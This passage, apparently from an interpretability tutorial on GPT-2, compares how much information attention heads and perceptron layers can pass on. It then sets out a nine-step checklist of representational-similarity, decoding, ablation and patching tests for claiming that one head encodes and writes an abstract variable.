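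Single heads are less prone to this problem than perceptrons. In GPT-2 small, the perceptron's output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can't affect its output. A head's output projection expands 64 numbers to 768 and usually loses no information. Later components may still ignore some directions, so anyone who patches part of a head's output should also patch the whole output and compare the results.

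### A checklist for one claim

Suppose a researcher claims that head H reads the variable at the third item of each finished example and writes the next variable at the final caret for retrieval heads to use.

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | A named vector, position and variable, and at least one rival, such as "H writes the rule" |
| 2. Choose prompts | Predicted matrices for the claim and its rivals that are nearly uncorrelated, which here requires different rules with the same next variable |
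| 3. Run RSA | A scaled score above the shuffling threshold on new prompts, and above the scores of most heads in the same layer |
| 4. Train a decoder | High accuracy on new tokens, and chance accuracy when the training labels are shuffled |
| 5. Replace H's output with its average over both rules | A larger fall in the right answer's log-probability than for other heads in the same layer |
| 6. Exchange H's output between ABA and ABB prompts with the same answer | A shift towards the other variable's answer, and almost none when both prompts follow the same rule |
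| 7. Patch the symbol abstraction heads in half of the prompts | A similarity matrix for H that follows the patched variables |
| 8. Patch H in half of the prompts | Similarity matrices for the retrieval heads' queries that follow the patched variables |
| 9. Change the format | The same results in steps 3 and 6, including when the exchange is between formats |

If H passes steps 3 and 4, we can say that it encodes the next variable. If it also passes step 5, we can say that the model needs H, and if it passes step 6, that the variable in H's output affects the answer. The full claim about reading and writing also requires steps 7 and 8. If step 9 fails, the description should name the format it holds for. If H fails step 5 or 6 on its own but passes together with other heads, the role belongs to the group.
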